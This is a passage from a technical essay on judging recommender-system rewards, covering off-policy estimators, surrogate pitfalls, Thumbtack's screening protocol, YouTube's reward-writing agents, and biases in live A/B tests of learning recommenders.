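Deffayet and colleagues also object that the test checks one step at a time, so it can't detect whether a policy improves the next ten sessions. They cite experiments in which short-sighted agents matched or beat agents trained for the long term. Adding a delayed outcome such as dwell time doesn't solve this, because it measures the lasting effect of one item rather than how a sequence of items changes the user.

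The test can also hide dangerous errors in the agent's value estimates. A system gets credit for ranking the right item third, but a live user may see only the first item, which the agent may badly overrate because the log contains little evidence about it. Many reinforcement-learning methods use the estimate for one step to compute the estimate for the step before, so a small error can spread until the agent predicts high returns for a policy that would do terribly.

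### Reweight the log to match the new policy

The main alternative is off-policy evaluation, which uses one policy's logs to estimate how a different policy would have performed. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile, 2019) compared the two approaches in a simulation with six simple recommenders. Next-item scores ranked the six very differently from a simulated A/B test. Off-policy evaluation gave wide intervals, but sorting the recommenders by the upper ends of those intervals recovered the true order.

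The basic method is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). It weights each logged outcome by how much more likely the new policy was to show that item:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_0$ is the logging policy, $x_i$ is the information the app had about the user, $a_i$ is the item it showed, and $r_i$ is the outcome. YouTube used the same ratio to train its REINFORCE recommender.

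In the example, the logging policy showed A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. To estimate the result of always showing B, we weight each of B's 32 satisfied clicks by $1/0.2 = 5$ and A's by zero, which gives $32 \times 5 / 1000 = 0.16$ satisfied clicks per impression. For always showing A, the weight on each of A's 96 satisfied clicks is $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and the estimate is $96 \times 1.25 / 1000 = 0.12$. B therefore has the higher estimate, even though A received three times as many satisfied clicks in the log.

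The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.03, so this log is too small to show whether the difference is real. At roughly 2,400 impressions, the difference should reach two standard errors, but random variation would still leave it below that threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of passing the threshold takes about 4,700 impressions. Most of the error comes from B, because it was shown only a few times and each showing counts as five.

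IPS also has an avoidable source of noise. Suppose the app happened to show B 220 times instead of 200, with 35 satisfied clicks. B's success rate is still about 16%, but IPS gives $35 \times 5/1000 = 0.175$, because it divides by the total number of impressions and B got more than its expected share. Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

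This gives $175/1100 = 0.159$. It introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows, and cuts the 2,400 impressions to about 2,000. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that subtracting the best constant from every outcome before weighting, then adding it back, is at least as accurate as self-normalisation once the log is large enough. The two methods are equally accurate in the two-video example, but subtracting the constant can be much more accurate when the new policy differs a lot from the old one.

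A model can reduce the noise further. The direct method trains a model $\hat q$ to predict the outcome of showing any item to any user, then averages its predictions for the items the new policy would choose. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, warn that if the model is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and the data don't easily reveal by how much. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

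$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q(x_i,\pi) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat q(x_i,\pi)$ is the prediction averaged over the new policy's choices for that user. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a rate of 0.20 for B. In the original log it expects 40 satisfied clicks from 200 showings, but there were only 32. The correction is $5 \times (32-40)/1000 = -0.04$, which brings the estimate back to 0.16.

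| Estimate for always showing B (true value 0.16) | 200 showings, 32 satisfied | 220 showings, 35 satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IPS | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.16 | 0.159 |
| Doubly robust | 0.16 | 0.155 |

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) showed that the doubly robust estimate is accurate if either the model of outcomes or the record of the old policy's probabilities is good. A platform that logs those probabilities can therefore use a mediocre model, though Saito and colleagues note that a bad enough model can make the estimate less accurate than plain IPS.

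Two candidate policies often agree about most users. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, observes that data from those users add noise to the comparison but no information. The remedy is to estimate the difference directly, with the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i) - \pi'(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

which is zero wherever the policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree. Say one policy always shows A, and the other shows B to a tenth of users, with the same success rates as before. The difference is then 0.004, and it takes about 24,000 impressions to reach two standard errors. A team that calculated a separate error for each policy and combined them as if they were independent would think it needed 84,000.

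### When reweighting fails

These methods work well with two videos, or with Pinterest's 49 pairs of weights, but they can fail completely with a large catalogue. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical platform with a million alternatives to its current favourite item and a billion logged impressions, spread evenly over a thousand kinds of user. The platform picks an item at random 1% of the time. Each kind of user therefore gets about 10,000 random impressions across a million items, so most items are shown once or never. If the true click rate is 1%, about 100 of those items will have a click from a single impression.

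The logging policy had a 1 in 100 million chance of showing any one of these items, so its click gets a weight of 100 million. Dividing that by the million impressions for that kind of user gives an estimated click rate of 100 clicks per impression, or 10,000%. Self-normalising reduces the estimate to a still absurd 100%. An agent looking for the best policy would choose these items. A cap on the weights prevents impossible estimates, but the team's choice of cap then largely determines whether an item clicked in its only showing appears to beat the current system.

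Sequences cause a similar problem because the weights multiply. If the logged policy picks at random from five options at each step, a deterministic new policy will match all ten steps in only about one in 10 million sessions. Deffayet and colleagues add that errors in training and testing are likely to be correlated. In the extreme case, an agent trained and tested with the same weights can look optimal whatever its real performance. Testing on a separate part of the log helps, but they know of no complete solution.

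They suggest a more modest test that estimates performance only on choices the old policy made often enough to provide evidence, and reports the share of the new policy's choices that fall outside that range. A policy that does poorly on the well-covered choices can be dropped, but one that does well on them is still mostly untested if 60% of its choices fall outside the log's coverage.

### Judge every reward by the same outcome

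Off-policy evaluation compares policies, so to compare rewards, a team needs to train a policy on each reward and then evaluate all the policies on the same outcome. In the example, the click reward's policy (always A) scores 0.30 on clicks, and the satisfied-click reward's policy (always B) scores 0.16 on satisfied clicks. The higher score doesn't make the click reward better, because the two scores measure different outcomes. On satisfied clicks, always showing A scores only 0.12.

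The outcome should match the written target as closely as the logged data allow. If the outcome takes a month to observe, the team may have it only for old data and be tempted to check whether the proposed reward correlates with it across users.

That check can pass even when the reward is harmful, because of the surrogate paradox. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of a subscription streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so viewing hours predict retention even if getting someone to watch more does nothing to retain them. An intervention might even raise viewing among people who were never going to leave while lowering it slightly among those who were. With invented numbers:

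| | Share of users | Monthly hours, before and after | Subscribers retained, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal users | 80% | 20, then 22 | 98%, then 98% |
| Wavering users | 20% | 5, then 4 | 70%, then 64% |
| Everyone | 100% | 17, then 18.4 | 92.4%, then 91.2% |

Hours rise and retention falls, although people who watch more are still more likely to stay.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, higher values of the proxy must go with better outcomes within each group. Second, the change must not reduce the share of users above any proxy value, not just raise the average. Third, among users with the same proxy value, those who received the change must do better. The second condition fails here because the share of people watching more than 4.5 hours drops from 100% to 80%. The team could see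 that within a month by plotting the distribution of hours. Testing the third condition requires the late outcome, so the team can do it only on finished experiments.

A company with many finished experiments can also check whether the changes that raised the proxy raised the outcome. Bibaut and colleagues warn of a trap here. If one test group happens to contain more people with free time, both its viewing and its retention will be high, and this chance correlation persists however many experiments the company adds. Their remedy, in its simplest form, splits every group in half:

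$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\,\bar Y_{a,1}}{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\,\bar S_{a,1}}$$

For each test group $a$, $\bar S_{a,0}$ and $\bar S_{a,1}$ are the average proxy in the two halves, and $\bar Y_{a,1}$ is the average outcome in the second half, each with the overall average subtracted. The random noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it cancels out over many groups. $\hat\beta$ estimates how much the outcome changes when an experiment changes the proxy by one unit.

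### Thumbtack's first check: direction

In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) address these concerns with a five-step protocol based on their work at the online marketplace Thumbtack. A bandit there chooses which of about five push notifications to send each user. The company wants conversions but counts them over 30 days, so the bandit has to learn from a reward that arrives sooner. The logged data come from a period when Thumbtack sent the notifications almost at random.

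The first check, alignment, tests whether the reward and the conversion rate rank messages in a similar order. A team averages both metrics for each message and computes the rank correlation between the averages. If the correlation is negative, a bandit trained on that reward will tend to favor messages that convert less often.

A simulated test used messages with true conversion rates from 10% to 30% and a proxy designed to overrate the worst messages most. The proxy's correlation with conversion was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across messages. The policy that maximised the proxy sent everyone the worst message, so conversions were 50% lower than with randomly chosen messages and 67% lower than with the best message.

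The same reversal occurred in public data on forest types, where no bias had been deliberately introduced. The researchers used a classifier's confidence as the proxy and gave rare types extra weight in training, which is a routine adjustment. As they increased that weight, the policy that maximised the proxy went from 50% better than the best fixed choice to 83% worse. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the check across types detected the problem while the ordinary correlation stayed positive. But at a middle setting, where the policy was already 27% worse than the best fixed choice, the correlation across types was still +0.21, so a team that stops only at a negative value would have missed the problem.

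Thumbtack's own same-day reward had this fault. It correlated positively with conversion across users, but its correlation across messages was about −0.8. Measuring the reward over a longer window made this second correlation positive. With only five messages, a random ordering would give −0.8 or lower about one time in 15, so the researchers treat the result as a warning, not proof. They recommend stopping if the correlation is clearly negative and otherwise going on to a live test.

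### Does the problem need personalisation, and can the agent learn?

The second check compares three options: always sending the best message, a bandit that learns one message for everyone, and a bandit that uses each user's context. If either simpler option performs as well as the contextual bandit, the extra complexity isn't worth it.

Average conversion rates can hide the benefit of personalisation or suggest a benefit that doesn't exist. In one simulation, users fell into five equal groups, and each message converted 40% of its own group and 15% of everyone else. Every message converted 20% overall, so a test of averages found no difference, yet matching messages to users doubled conversions. In another simulation, some messages were slightly better than others but users didn't differ. The contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, which could easily be mistaken for successful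 personalisation. All of that gain came from avoiding weak messages, and it vanished when the policy was compared with the best single message. In practice, a team may not know which message is best. In 31% of the runs, the one that looked best in the training data wasn't the best in the later data.

The third check is whether the agent can learn from the reward quickly enough. This depends largely on the reward's density, the share of events that carry a usable signal. Lee and colleagues built two rewards with the same best policy. The bandit observed one after every event and the other after 10% of events. Training on the complete log produced the best policy with either reward, so a single off-policy estimate was the same for both. When the bandit learned one event at a time, the dense reward was ahead by up to 50 percentage points before the two converged.

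They measured this by replay, in which a program goes through a random log in order and the bandit picks a message for each event. If its choice matches the logged one, the bandit learns from the outcome; otherwise the program skips the event. With five messages, this discards about four fifths of the log, so the researchers rely only on the shape and order of the learning curves. In a separate open-source simulation, training on the dense reward closed about 76% of the gap between a random and an ideal policy after 18,000 rounds, while training on the sparse one closed 39%.

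This is a problem for a platform that wants to learn from surveys. If the two-video app learned whether users were satisfied on only a tenth of impressions, it would need about 24,000 impressions for the comparison that took 2,400. That is a good reason to predict the missing answers or to combine the survey with a more frequent signal that passes the alignment check. The shortage of answers doesn't justify choosing clicks because they are plentiful, since a dense but misaligned reward leads the agent to the wrong policy sooner.

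### Honest intervals and waiting time

The fourth check is whether the error bars are small enough to detect the expected improvement. If an app picks one of five messages at random for each send, a new deterministic policy will match only about 2,000 of 10,000 logged sends. At a conversion rate of 20%, the standard error is then 0.9 percentage points, too large to detect an improvement to 21%. A better reward can't fix this, so the team needs more data or a live test.

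An estimator can produce a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value. Saito and colleagues released logs from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which ran a random policy and a bandit side by side for a week. Researchers can use one policy's log to predict the other's click rate, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. Lee and colleagues did this with a sample of about 10,000 impressions. The bandit's true click rate was 0.420%. The direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true rate, while IPS and the doubly robust method gave intervals about 20 times as wide that included it. A team that chose the method with the narrowest interval would have picked the one whose interval missed the true rate. The protocol calls for the doubly robust estimator, with intervals from the percentiles of repeated resampling.

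The last check is how long the process will take. With a 7-day reward, two weeks to enrol users and a 30-day conversion window, the first trustworthy result arrives after about 51 days. More traffic makes it possible to detect smaller effects, but doesn't shorten the reward or conversion windows. In the simulation, a bandit with a 14-day reward had still not converged after 60 days.

### What happened when Thumbtack deployed the new reward

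Thumbtack then ran a new test with the reward selected using the protocol, again with five messages, and sent 10% of messages at random. The random data largely supported the choice. A one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. Adding a session signal to the chosen reward roughly tripled the share of users who gave the bandit something to learn from, and led to the same policy. In the one segment of users where the messages really differed, the trained policy did 43% better than random assignment.

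The main business result was still null. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages, which were about equally effective in the segment that produced most conversions, so no reward could have led the bandit to a better one. That explanation fits the data, but the 43% comes from an exploratory analysis of one subgroup, and the 25-day ranking is uncertain because the messages performed so similarly. Lee and colleagues also did not run the decisive experiment, which would randomly assign users to a bandit with the old reward or one with the new.

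They acknowledge other limits. All the live evidence comes from one company and a handful of messages. The protocol needs a log with random choices and known probabilities, has no numerical thresholds, and doesn't model how the relation between reward and outcome might drift. Passing all five checks means only that a reward is worth testing on users. The protocol covers only bandits, so it can't show whether a sequential agent would learn to prime people with alarming clips.

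### YouTube's agents that write rewards

Screening matters more when candidate rewards are easy to produce. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube uses language-model agents to propose changes to its recommenders, write the code, and run the tests. The agents can change the training method, the network structure or the reward. In the main deployment, they work on a reinforcement-learning model that ranks videos on the watch page.

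Wang and colleagues describe the task as two nested optimisation problems. The inner one trains the recommender under a given configuration $\Phi$, which includes the reward:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,\Phi)$$

The outer one looks for the configuration whose trained recommender does best on the north-star metrics $\mathcal{M}$, within limits $C$ on quantities such as training cost:

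$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi}\, \mathcal{M}\big(\theta^*(\Phi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the logs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}$ for the training loss. Solving the inner problem takes hours on stored data, while solving the outer one takes days or weeks of noisy results from live users.

The agents can compare losses for most changes because the model still predicts the same thing, but a new reward changes what it predicts, so the losses are no longer comparable. For video A, the best constant prediction has an average squared error of $0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$ for clicks and $0.12 \times 0.88 \approx 0.11$ for satisfied clicks. The second error is lower only because satisfied clicks are rarer, and a model could predict a reward that is always zero with no error.

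The reward-writing agent therefore uses a separate metric to compare candidate rewards. It queries the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, then writes a reward from what it finds. A tool trains a model on that reward and measures, for example, how well the model's predictions match which videos people watched for a long time. A second agent ranks the candidates once a day, decides which to test in live experiments, and stops unpromising experiments.

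The best new reward multiplied the old one by a factor that depended on whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. It raised YouTube's site-wide metric by 0.05%, with a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.08%, and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. In two weeks, the agents also found better values for four settings in an existing reward, which added another 0.05% site-wide. Engineers had tried for months to find values that improved both metrics. On average, the agents' launches, including those that didn't change the reward, beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric.

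These are real gains on a mature system, and the language models cost only about $20,000 over six months. Engineers still supply the initial idea and review the final results. They also choose the north-star metrics, the guardrails and the offline metric, and those choices determine what the agents can discover. If the offline metric is long viewing, the agents will tend to find rewards that predict long viewing, whether or not people are glad they watched. The pattern about shared videos is only a correlation, like the one between viewing hours and retention, so someone has to ask whether showing more of those videos would help users.

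The agents can run roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with at most about 10 for engineers, so chance findings are more of a problem. If a team screens 100 rewards that are no better than the current one, two or three will appear significantly better at the usual 95% level. A team can reserve part of the log to retest the rewards that pass the screen and discard any whose advantage disappears.

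### What simulators can add

A simulator can play out a whole sequence under a new policy, so it can show long-run effects that reweighted logs usually can't. Aouali and colleagues distinguish two uses of simulators. The first is to test whether a learning method can find a good policy at all in an artificial world. The second is to fit a model of users to real logs and rely on its predictions for new recommendations, which requires a much more accurate simulator.

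The first use is safer, and it works for rewards as well as learning methods. Deffayet and colleagues recommend testing under many different assumptions about users. For example, simulating the one-video-a-day app with different return rates would show that A overtakes B once more than 10% of lapsed users come back each day. The team would then need to measure the true return rate, which the simulation can't determine.

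Recent simulators use language models to play the users. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi et al., 2026) gives each simulated user a personality, a daily schedule, a budget and a reason for opening the app. Another language model rated these users' behaviour as more humanlike than that of earlier simulators. That rating is weak evidence that the simulator can screen rewards, because a simulated user can seem convincing and still respond to a new policy differently from a real one. Bougie and colleagues also compared their simulated results with real A/B tests, which is a much better check.

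*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison part of a benchmark built from 64,729 shopping sessions on a large Asian e-commerce platform. It runs the same two recommendation policies in each simulator and in a real A/B test. The paper's own simulator, trained on real shopping sessions, came closest to the effect measured in the A/B test. But one pair of policies is too few to establish that a simulator would rank other policies correctly.

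A simulator fitted to logs also has to extrapolate to items the logs barely cover, and an agent trained in it will learn to favor items whose reward the simulator overestimates. If the simulated users have fixed tastes, the simulator will show no induced preference shift under any reward. Before using a simulator to rank new rewards, a team should simulate its completed A/B tests, including some in which the new policy lost, and check how often the simulated winner matches the real one.

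## Test the reward on live users and keep checking it

A simulator that correctly predicts the winners of old A/B tests may still be wrong about a new reward, so the team eventually has to test the reward on real users. An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so apart from the version they get, the two groups differ only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

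Comparing the groups predicts the effect of a full launch only if one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) repeats a classic example from farming, in which rain washes fertiliser from a treated plot onto a neighbouring untreated one.

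### How a closed loop breaks the comparison

Jeunen argues that most live tests of learning recommenders violate the assumption even if the users never interact. Both versions usually train on the same log or use features that everyone's behaviour updates, so data from one group change what the other group sees.

In the earlier example, two new videos have click rates of 0.35 and 0.25. A greedy version, which always shows the current leader, loses at least 12 clicks per 1,000 views on average, while a version that picks at random for 10% of views loses about 5. If both versions learn from the same log, however, the random showings soon correct the greedy version's mistakes. The greedy version then loses almost nothing, while the exploring version still loses about 5. The greedy version wins the test and the company launches it, but without the other version's random showings, it no longer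 gets the data that corrected its mistakes.

Jeunen simulated five bandit methods choosing among 11 items with click rates from 5% to 15%, over two million rounds and 20 repetitions. When the methods shared data, greedy methods did very well and the method that explored at random 5% of the time came last. The random explorer rose to second when each method had separate data, and Thompson sampling was clearly the best. The simulation shows that a ranking can reverse, but it is much simpler than a real platform, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

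*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that when two algorithms share data during a test, the test tends to favour the worse one if its fault is exploring too little, but still identifies the better one if the fault is exploring too much. The paper measures performance by regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. For example, a greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that explores.

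They also propose a check that companies can run while gradually expanding a test. If overall performance falls as more users get the apparent winner, the comparison is probably misleading. But this warning could come late. In the two-video example, even a 1% exploring group would supply enough random showings for the greedy version to keep choosing well, so performance would fall only after everyone had moved to the greedy version and new videos had arrived.

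A new reward can cause the same problem. Suppose it encourages people to try unfamiliar subjects. The agent trained on the old reward also learns about those subjects from their responses, so the old reward looks better than it would without that data, and the test understates the benefit of the new reward.

The error can also favour the new version. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a test in which one version uses information that the other lacks. Suppose the new version uses data on which users have a baby and shows baby videos to those users, who click. The old version lacks that data and learns only that baby videos get many clicks, so it recommends them to everyone and does worse than before the test. The problem lasts as long as the two versions share a log.

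### Evidence from a live recommender

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the effect of shared training data "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They looked for it in a 25% test that assigned whole countries to one of two versions of a large recommender. The new version promoted recently published content. People in countries that kept the old version also watched more of this content, and the increase was larger where their viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that got the new version. In the countries that got the new version, overlap made almost no difference.

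One would expect this if data from the new version were changing the old version's recommendations. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with earlier behaviour isn't rigorous proof, because countries with similar tastes may follow the same trends.

In their simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, the worst ordinary tests overestimated the rate at which users accepted a version's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The bias usually shrank as the version's share of users grew, because the other version then did less exploration for it to learn from. Results can therefore be most misleading during the small pilot stage of a launch.

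### What the fixes cost

A simplified version of the paper's model shows what each design does. User $i$'s outcome is

$$Y_i = \beta_{z_i} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_{z_j}$$

where $z_i$ is the version user $i$ gets, $\beta$ is that version's direct effect, $w_{ij}$ is how much user $j$'s data inform recommendations for user $i$, and $\gamma$ is how useful the data from a version are. Suppose the old version explores more, with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 2$, while the new one has $\beta = 10.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The weights $w_{ij}$ for each user add up to 1.

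| Design | New version | Old version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version launched to everyone | 11.5 | 12.0 | −0.5 |
| Half the users each, shared log | 12.0 | 11.5 | +0.5 |
| Half the users each, separate logs | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Groups that supply 80% of their own relevant data | 11.6 | 11.9 | −0.3 |

With **separate logs**, each agent trains only on its own group's data. This stops one version from learning from the other's data, but both have less data than they would after launch, and the loss may hurt one more than the other. With a 1% test group, the new agent would also be compared with an old one that has 99 times as much data. Brennan and colleagues describe fixing this by giving the two versions equally large groups and leaving everyone else on the old version and out of the analysis. Li and colleagues add that separate data may mean training and storing a second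 set of neural networks for every test. *BAFF* (2026), which studies advertising auctions, treats separation as a matter of degree, since a team can include some of the other version's log in an agent's training data.

**Clusters.** The platform randomises whole groups of similar users, such as those in one country. This works if the recommender learns what to show each group mostly from that group's own data. If only 30% of the data came from within the group, the difference in the table would be +0.2, which again favours the wrong version. Clusters also make results less precise. If outcomes within a group of 1,000 users have a correlation of 0.01, the group provides about as much information as 91 independent users.

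**Splitting the catalogue as well as the users** means that each half of the users sees only its own half of the items. In the main simulation, this reduced bias the most and clustering reduced it the least. However, a recommender may perform differently with half as many items.

**Switching everyone back and forth.** The platform gives all users one version for a while, then the other. The two versions never run at once, but a product recommended in one period may sell in the next, and outside events also affect sales, as when rain increases umbrella sales. Weekly switching is poorly suited to testing an agent that is supposed to affect next month's retention.

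None of these designs automatically shows how creators will respond. A publisher has little reason to adapt to a reward that affects only 1% of its audience. A platform can randomise creators instead, for example by boosting new videos from 1% of them. But these videos then outrank videos from the other 99%, an advantage they would lose if every new video were boosted. Li and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier research, which places the boosted videos where they would rank if all new videos were boosted. That corrects the ranking but doesn't show what creators would make after a full launch. A test across whole language markets comes closer, because most of a creator's audience then gets recommendations based on the same reward.

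### Keep a holdout group when there is something to learn

A holdout group stays on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. It can reveal slow effects and the combined effect of many launches. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports on such a test at Netflix. Better recommendations led people to complete 1.3% more titles and give 0.57% more positive thumbs ratings. The study counts a title as completed if someone watches it for a set time, such as 30 minutes, or to the end if it is shorter.

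Holdouts delay improvements for the users in them, which can be serious when the change is a safety measure, as with TikTok's control group. *SQR* (2018) warns that companies often leave holdouts running and then end the test without learning anything. It recommends them mainly when users' responses may change over time, when users need time to discover a feature, or when an unusually large gain will go into a financial forecast.

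A holdout also doesn't remove symbiosis bias. If the old agent keeps training on all users' logs, it gradually learns from the new agent's choices, and the holdout group no longer shows what would have happened without the launch.

### Randomise the reward itself

A team testing a new reward should compare two agents that differ only in their reward, with the same network, candidate items, exploration rate, training schedule and amount of data. Thumbtack's deployment didn't include this comparison, so the company couldn't tell what its new reward had contributed.

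Each agent also needs time to learn before its results count. I would add a third group whose agent has the old reward but a different random starting point. If the two old-reward agents differ by 0.4%, a 0.3% gain from the new reward isn't convincing, even if the confidence interval across users is narrow.

Before the test starts, the team should write down the north-star metric, the guardrails, the length of the test and the result that would justify a launch. The north-star metric must not be one of the rewards, because an agent trained on satisfied clicks will tend to beat the control group on satisfied clicks. For the short-video app described earlier, the team could ask people a month later whether their time on the app was worthwhile. If 60% normally say yes, the team needs about 38,000 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change. At a 5% response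 rate, it would have to contact about 750,000 people per group.

Each guardrail metric needs a limit on how much loss is acceptable. "No significant harm" is a poor rule because a harmful change can easily pass it when the test is noisy. If satisfaction really falls by one point and the standard error is also one point, the test will miss the drop about five times in six. A better rule requires the confidence interval to exclude any loss larger than the limit, so the team collects more data if the result is uncertain. Having many guardrails also makes false alarms more likely. If a team checks ten independent guardrails at the 5% level, a harmless change will trigger at least one alarm 40% of the time.

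### Run the test past the first reaction

*Evaluating for the Long Term*, by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that the size of an effect often changes over time but its direction rarely does. When Pinterest tested badges, for example, the gain in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%.

Changes to content quality are an exception. Facebook removed some quality checks, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three months. A new reward usually changes the quality of what people see, so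 it is likely to resemble these cases more than a change to a button.

Sigerson and colleagues also report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If half of the remaining effect arrives each month after that, a two-week test captures only about 28% of the final effect, while a three-month test captures about 88%. Other effects fade over time, as in the field experiment from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, where the effect on night-time use shrank from 13.8% in the first period to 3.6% in the ninth.

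A team can plot the difference between groups week by week and keep the test running until the difference levels off. It should also compare people who joined the test at different times. If recent arrivals respond as strongly as the earliest users did at first, and the response then fades among both, novelty is a likely explanation.

### Report results by user group

An average can also point the wrong way without any change in how individuals respond. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves that a test can show higher retention even though the change permanently reduces the number of users. Here is an example with 100 regular and 300 casual users joining each month:

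| | Regular users | Casual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retention, old then new reward | 90%, then 88% | 40%, then 46% | |
| Users at the start | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Still there after a month, old reward | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Still there after a month, new reward | 880 | 230 | 1,110 |
| Long-run number of users, new reward | 833 | 556 | 1,389 |

After a month the platform has ten more users with the new reward, but in the long run it has 111 fewer, a loss of 7%. Regular users stay for so long that a small fall in their monthly retention loses the platform more users than a larger rise among casual users adds. Pinterest's first penalty for shallow closeups also looked good on average, but less active users gradually left, so regular users aren't always the group that shrinks.

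*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) checked how often a proxy's effect within one group was opposite to the overall long-term effect. This happened in 68% of group comparisons in video data and 13% in advertising data. The experiments were simulated, and the video data covered only about 7,000 people, so many of the reversals may be noise. A team should choose a few groups in advance, such as new users, heavy users and minors, and repeat the test if any other group appears to suffer.

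### Choose proxies from past experiments

When the north-star metric is too slow or noisy for routine decisions, a team can use old experiments to find a proxy. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, by Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), defines a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north-star metric:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

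Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. Noise is the sampling variance of the proxy's measured effect in one experiment, and signal is how much the proxy's true effect varies between experiments.

The right proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose that in a test with a million users, clicks have $\rho = 0.5$ and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25, while predicted satisfaction has $\rho = 0.8$ and a ratio of 4. Clicks are then the better proxy, scoring 0.45 against 0.36. With ten million users, both ratios fall by a factor of ten, and predicted satisfaction is better, scoring 0.68 against 0.49.

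Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 A/B tests of an industrial recommender. On held-out tests, their weighted combination of three metrics scored 0.302 on this measure, compared with 0.258 for the best single metric. The improvement is useful, but 0.302 is still a weak correlation.

Netflix has used past tests in a similar way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how 123 of them helped justify a new proxy, which the company then computed for 257 tests. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* describes another Netflix programme, in which the proxy is clicks and the north star is plays. For a test with five million people per group, the best mix was 52% clicks and 48% plays. With 25 million per group, plays got about 90% of the weight. The paper's simulations also show that a bigger test doesn't make up for a poor proxy. With enough users,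 even a tiny change in clicks becomes statistically significant, so a team that looks only at clicks launches more changes that don't increase plays.

The early value of the north-star metric is often a good proxy for its later value. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict conclusions at day 63 and were right about 95% of the time. However, the predictions missed about a third of the versions that the day-63 results would have favoured launching. Because most versions had no clear benefit, never launching anything would also have matched the day-63 launch decisions about nine times in ten.

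All these methods rely on the next experiment resembling past ones. A new reward makes that less likely, because past tests may show how clicks relate to satisfaction when no agent was being trained to maximise clicks. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. I would require one for any change of reward, and use the proxies only for smaller changes under a reward that has already passed such an experiment.

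### Netflix's counterfactual measurements

Between experiments, a team also needs to know which parts of the system are producing its results. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix estimates how much results would change if the recommender lost one item and replaced it with the next-best choice. The paper calls this difference the item's incrementality.

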